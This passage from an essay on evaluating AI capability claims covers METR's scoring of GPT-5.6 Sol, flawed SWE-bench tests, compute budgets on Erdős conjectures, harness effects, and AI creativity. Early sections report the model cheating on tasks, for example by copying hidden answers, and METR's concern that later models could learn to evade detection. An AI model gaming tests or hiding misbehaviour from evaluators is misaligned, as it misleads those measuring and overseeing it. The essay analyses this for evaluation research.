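| Nothing, because METR drops them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | over 270 hours | none published |

According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the lowest figure puts GPT-5.6 roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, and the highest is nearly seven weeks of full-time human work.

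An invented example shows how the estimates can spread so far. A model makes ten attempts at each of three tasks, and cheats more often as they get longer:

| Task length | Honest successes | Honest failures | Cheating | Success rate if cheating fails | If dropped | If it succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 8 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 89% | 90% |
| 16 hours | 3 | 3 | 4 | 30% | 50% | 70% |
| 64 hours | 1 | 2 | 7 | 10% | 33% | 80% |

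If cheating counts as failure, the success rate falls to 50 percent on tasks of around 9 hours. If we exclude the cheating attempts, it falls to 50 percent at 16 hours, but only three attempts remain for the longest task. If cheating counts as success, the rate never falls to 50 percent in the data, so we can only tell that the 50 percent point is beyond 64 hours.

METR considers none of its three estimates robust. The 11.3-hour estimate depends on how well METR detects cheating, since every cheat it misses counts as a success. It could also understate the model's ability, because a model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. The estimate that drops cheating attempts has no data for several of the most informative long tasks, so its interval extends to more than five years of full-time work. The 270-hour estimate is far outside the range in which METR trusts its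 tasks.

The task lengths are also uncertain. In January, METR (2026) acknowledged that it had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. METR did conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models, but it based this on the long-term trend and on other test scores, which OpenAI had supplied.

### What to count

METR usually counts only results that meet the goal, which is the right rule for someone who wants to use the results. A company that needs a fault repaired gains nothing from a program that exploits the tests instead of repairing it. The rule also keeps the meaning of a score stable when exploits become more common, provided evaluators catch them.

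Scoring every exploit as zero loses information that matters for safety. A model that searched its environment until it found hidden source code gets the same score as one that gave up. Someone assessing risk needs to know about the first model's skill, because the same skill might help it get past security restrictions. There is therefore a good case for counting exploits as evidence of search ability.

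But it would be a mistake to count an exploit as completing the task. Suppose a task takes a person 100 hours, but the answer is in an unprotected file that a person could find in 20 minutes. A model that copies the answer has shown that it can do a 20-minute task. To measure skill at finding exploits, we would have to time people looking for the same exploits. METR's figure of over 270 hours isn't based on such timings, so it is a poor measure even of search power.

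Changes in the number of exploits over time are also hard to interpret. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so openly, since this suggests that OpenAI would notice worse behaviour. METR writes that it might become more worried if later models appeared to misbehave much less, because they could have learned to avoid detection.

A third option is to report valid solutions, exploits and ordinary failures separately. This is the best basis for scientific credit, because an exploit can be a discovery of a different kind. The search that beat the Q\*bert record, for example, deserves credit for finding a bug but not for playing well. Someone must still decide which results are exploits, and separate reporting doesn't produce a single number for ranking models. It seems the best default anyway, because readers can calculate the other two scores from it, whereas they couldn't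 tell from "11.3 hours" alone that some of the failures were exploits.

### Correct answers that tests reject

Evaluators also make the opposite mistake and reject solutions that meet the goal. This matters especially for unexpected solutions, because people tend to write tests with a particular answer in mind.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of a well-known benchmark that OpenAI helped create. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real software bugs, and a model passes if its fix satisfies tests it can't see. OpenAI examined the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in at least 59.4 percent of the 138.

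In 35.5 percent of the audited problems, the tests required programs to match details of the original programmer's solution. One task was to make a diagram tool recognise a certain kind of label in Python programs. The tests tried to load a function called "get_annotation", which the task description never mentioned, so a program that did the job correctly but used another name would fail. In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked for features that were not in the description.

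The 59.4 percent is a share of only the problems that were difficult for o3. It amounts to 82 faulty problems, or 16.4 percent of the full benchmark. If no honest solution could pass any of them, the highest honest score would be 83.6 percent. The best published score at the time was 80.9 percent, so the apparent limit on the models may have come largely from the tests.

Some models could also pass the tests from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one case, its written reasoning used memorized information about when the software's developers had introduced a setting that the tests required but the description did not. Every leading model that OpenAI checked could reproduce parts of some problems or their original solutions.

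Such tests favour a model that has memorised the human answer over one that works out its own. Suppose that 2 percent of a model's valid solutions are novel, and that the tests reject half of the novel ones but only 5 percent of the familiar ones. Only about 1 percent of the solutions that pass will then be novel, so counting only passes would underestimate the model's originality by about half. Reading a sample of the rejected answers would reveal the problem.

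Replacing the benchmark doesn't necessarily fix the problem. OpenAI recommended a newer one, SWE-Bench Pro, but estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30 percent of its tasks are also broken.

### The same problems on a larger budget

Formal proofs avoid both kinds of error, as long as the formal statement is right. Even then, how capable a model appears depends on how much compute it can use.

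In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom tested five models on 68 mathematical conjectures for Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress. Bloom, who runs the Erdős problems website, chose conjectures that were open in August 2026 and would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person solved them. Each model had one attempt per conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours, and had to write its proof or disproof in Lean. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four models solved none.

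The researchers also gave Astra more attempts, often with larger budgets. The number of solved conjectures depends on what one includes:

| Attempts included | Solved, out of 68 | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| One per conjecture, up to $300 each | 2 | $20,000 |
| All of Epoch's attempts with Astra | 5 | over $220,000 |
| Anyone's, up to 29 October 2026 | 17 | unknown |

The last row comes from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), which counts solutions by both people and AI. Many of these solutions come from manuscripts that OpenAI released in October.

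Problem 1 on Bloom's list shows how arbitrary the cut-off can be. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two selections have the same total. The set {3, 5, 6, 7} qualifies, and its largest number, 7, is a little under half of 2⁴. Erdős asked whether the largest number in such a set of n numbers must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. The question dates from 1931, when he was 18, and he called it "perhaps my first serious problem".

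Astra disproved this during the main run. Epoch had calculated the model's spending at an older model's prices, which were about half the real ones. At the correct prices, the disproof had cost $405, which was $105 over the limit, so Adamczewski and Bloom removed it from the score. They were right to apply their rule, but a reader who saw only "2 of 68" would not know that the model had also settled a 95-year-old question.

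The cost of a successful attempt can be equally misleading. Astra's cheapest disproof of another conjecture cost $47, while the main run cost about $10,000 per conjecture solved. Spending more doesn't always help, either. Astra made two to five attempts at each of 56 of the unsolved conjectures, 172 in total, and all failed.

Writing the proof in Lean also uses some of the budget. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the example of the unit distance result, which took 18 pages as a written proof and 1.2 million lines in Lean. A model could find a correct argument and run out of money before finishing the translation.

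### The same model with a better memory

The software around a model, often called a harness, can matter more than the budget. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7 percent with one harness and 99.9 percent with another.

The first harness is the same for every company's models, and it let Astra carry forward only the notes it wrote. The second kept the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condensed long histories. It was also cheaper, with the best run costing about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the first harness. Astra scored 96.7 percent with the second harness even with its reasoning setting at "none".

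OpenAI had seen a similar effect in July. In its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent when it could keep its reasoning and summarise its history. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48 percent. People remember what they were thinking one move ago, so the model's lower score partly reflected having to start afresh on every turn.

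ARC Prize publishes both results because a common harness is better for comparing models, while a company's own harness gives a better idea of what its model can do in practice. Comparing scores from different harnesses causes problems. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9 percent on one harness with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent on the other.

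These cases suggest treating success and failure differently. A valid success proves that a system can produce the result with the reported budget and help, while a failure shows only that one budget and set-up were not enough.

### Questions to ask about a claimed discovery

Announcements of AI discoveries often leave out the information needed to judge them. Adamczewski and Bloom cite a 2026 lecture in which Terence Tao complained that "successes are announced and failures are not", and that companies often don't disclose costs, human guidance or overlap with earlier work. With the problems of faulty scoring added, six questions cover most of what a reader needs to know:

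1. **Does the result meet the goal under an independent check?** Repeating the test that guided the search is not enough.
2. **New compared with what?** A result may be missing from one website, from all published work, or from everything anyone has written down. These are very different claims.
3. **What did people supply?** This covers the whole human prior, from the choice of problem to any hints during the search.
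4. **How many attempts were there, and what did they cost?** The failures belong in the total. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* reports that Noam Brown admitted OpenAI had also tried other major problems without success, but the company did not disclose how many.
5. **Does the result transfer?** A solution that works only on one chip, against one opponent or in one simulator may still be useful there, but the claim should be limited accordingly.
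6. **Can people explain it?** An explanation isn't necessary for a result to be valid, but it helps us predict where the result will fail and shows whether people can build on it.

Suppose a building company announces that its AI has discovered a concrete that uses 40 percent less cement than usual but is just as strong. The search scored each mix by the strength of small cubes crushed seven days after casting.

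A university laboratory makes new cubes and tests them after 28 days and again after a winter outdoors. The top mix turns out to be an exploit, because its additive makes it harden quickly but leaves it weak. The fourth-best mix keeps its strength but cracks in frost, so it is valid for indoor floors but not for bridges.

Nobody can find the fourth mix in journals or patents, although several patents describe its main change, replacing some of the cement with volcanic ash. The company's engineers had chosen the twelve permitted ingredients, and a chemist had suggested including the ash. So we can credit the search with the proportions and the combination, but not with the idea of using ash.

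The company tested 600 mixes at $200 each, for a total of $120,000. With so many tests, the best result could be partly luck. If all 600 mixes were equally strong and each measurement had a random error with a standard deviation of 2 megapascals, the top-scoring mix would still appear about 6 megapascals stronger than it was. The university's test of fresh cubes avoids this problem, because the lucky errors from the first test don't carry over.

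When another factory tries the mix with ash from a different volcano, the concrete loses a fifth of its strength. The chemist then works out that the mix depends on how much glass the ash contains, and correctly predicts which of three other ashes will work. With that explanation, other factories can use the mix too.

After all this, the company could fairly claim to have found a useful and apparently unpublished mix for indoor floors. To claim that engineers would not have found it, the company would need evidence that many of them had tried to reduce cement use with similar ingredients and failed.

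### Is a search creative?

None of the six questions is about whether the AI was creative. Boden defines creativity as the ability to produce ideas or artefacts that are new, surprising and valuable, and many of the results from Go and mathematics meet that standard. Her definition is useful because requiring all three properties excludes both random noise and textbook methods.

Calling a result creative can hide whether it is a solution or an exploit. The boat's circuit in the lagoon was new and surprising to its designers, and it was valuable if value means a high score. The survey *Creativity in AI* (2024) notes that some researchers would remove value from the definition, which would make it even easier for exploits to count as creative. So before calling a result creative, we have to settle who it is valuable to.

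A deeper dispute is whether the result alone is enough to judge creativity. In *On the Creativity of AI Agents*, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) distinguish a functionalist view, which judges creativity by its products, from an ontological view, which also considers the process and the person behind them. They think language-model agents are creative in the first sense but lack important parts of the second.

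#### Intention

The philosopher Berys Gaut supports the second view with an example that *Creativity Reconsidered* (Pearson, Dennis and Cheong, 2026) discusses. Someone walking through a studio knocks over some paint, which lands on a canvas and happens to form a beautiful, original picture. Gaut says this person has not been creative, because the picture was pure luck. Elliot Samuel Paul and Dustin Stokes add that calling people creative praises them, and that we don't praise people for things they weren't responsible for. On this account, creativity requires intention, which present AI systems seem to lack. According to *Human Creativity and AI* (2025), Gaut also requires some understanding and judgement, so a purely mechanical search would not qualify.

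Pearson and colleagues disagree, arguing that creativity is an ability that depends on being organised in a way that could produce other new, valuable and surprising things. Intentions are good evidence of that ability in people, but other evidence can exist. This explains the paint example without requiring intention, because someone who knocks over paint again will probably just make a mess.

On their view, repeated trials are relevant to whether a machine is creative. Astra disproved one of Epoch's conjectures in all six of its attempts, and Adamczewski and Bloom's first impression is that it used three distinct arguments. Such repeated success is very different from an accident with paint. But it doesn't show that Astra intended anything in Gaut's sense, so his followers could accept the evidence and still deny that the model is creative.

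Pearson and colleagues also cite the growing use of the phrase "creative AI" in books and newspapers. This is weaker support because, as they admit, the phrase also appears in denials that AI is creative. And we can't determine from popular usage whether a machine has the ability they describe.

#### Insight in AlphaGo

Halina (2021), in *Insightful artificial intelligence*, applies tests that psychologists use for animals rather than arguing from intuitions about the word "insightful". Researchers look for two abilities behind insightful problem solving: trying out actions mentally before taking them, and a general understanding of how things work, which lets an animal use an object in a new way.

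Halina argues that AlphaGo has something like the first, because its tree search tries out possible moves before it plays one. It lacks the second, because everything it has learned is about standard Go. Even so, she credits it with transformational creativity, the kind Boden thought hardest, because it changed how people think about the game. Sayings such as "the second line is the route to defeat" had helped players learn, but may also have stopped them from considering good moves. AlphaGo sometimes played repeatedly along the second line and did well.

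Mind Matters' *Why AI Appears To Create Things* (2019) credits all the creativity in AlphaGo's play to the DeepMind team. It argues that AlphaGo chose every move because its training suggested that the move was good, so Move 37 took no more insight than an ordinary one. The article is right that we can learn little about the program from our own surprise. But the DeepMind team did not know the move, so giving the team all the credit leaves out the search's contribution.

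Carchidi (2022) argues in *Do submarines swim?* that people attribute human qualities to AlphaGo because they have never examined human intelligence carefully. They take their own abilities for granted, so they miss what is distinctive about them and assume that a machine with similar results must work in a similar way. This is a good reason not to infer a human-like process from a good move. It doesn't count against Halina's conclusion, since she argues that AlphaGo's process differs from that of animals.

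A crow named Betty illustrates the risk. In 2002, researchers reported that she had bent a straight piece of wire into a hook and used it to lift a small bucket of food out of a tube. She had almost no experience with such material, so it looked like a flash of insight. Later studies found that wild crows of her species make hooked tools naturally. Betty's solution still worked, but it was weaker evidence of insight now that researchers knew more about the abilities she brought to the task. The same can happen when someone finds a model's "new" idea in its training data.

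#### Understanding

Franceschelli and Musolesi doubt that language-model agents can be transformationally creative. They argue that these models can combine and extend human ideas but can't abandon the assumptions behind them, because the models learn the patterns of human language. They allow an exception for models that further training has moved away from those patterns. Reinforcement learning might do this, so their argument is weakest for the systems that most need judging. They also concede that nobody knows how to test for transformational creativity systematically.

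Halina's point about general understanding is easier to test. In Tibetan Go, a player who occupies all four corners of the board gets extra points. A human player can adapt to this rule after hearing it once, but AlphaGo can't, because it learned to value positions only under the standard rules. So someone who wants to use a program's solution elsewhere has good reason to ask about understanding. They can start by changing a rule and checking whether the solution, or the program, still works.
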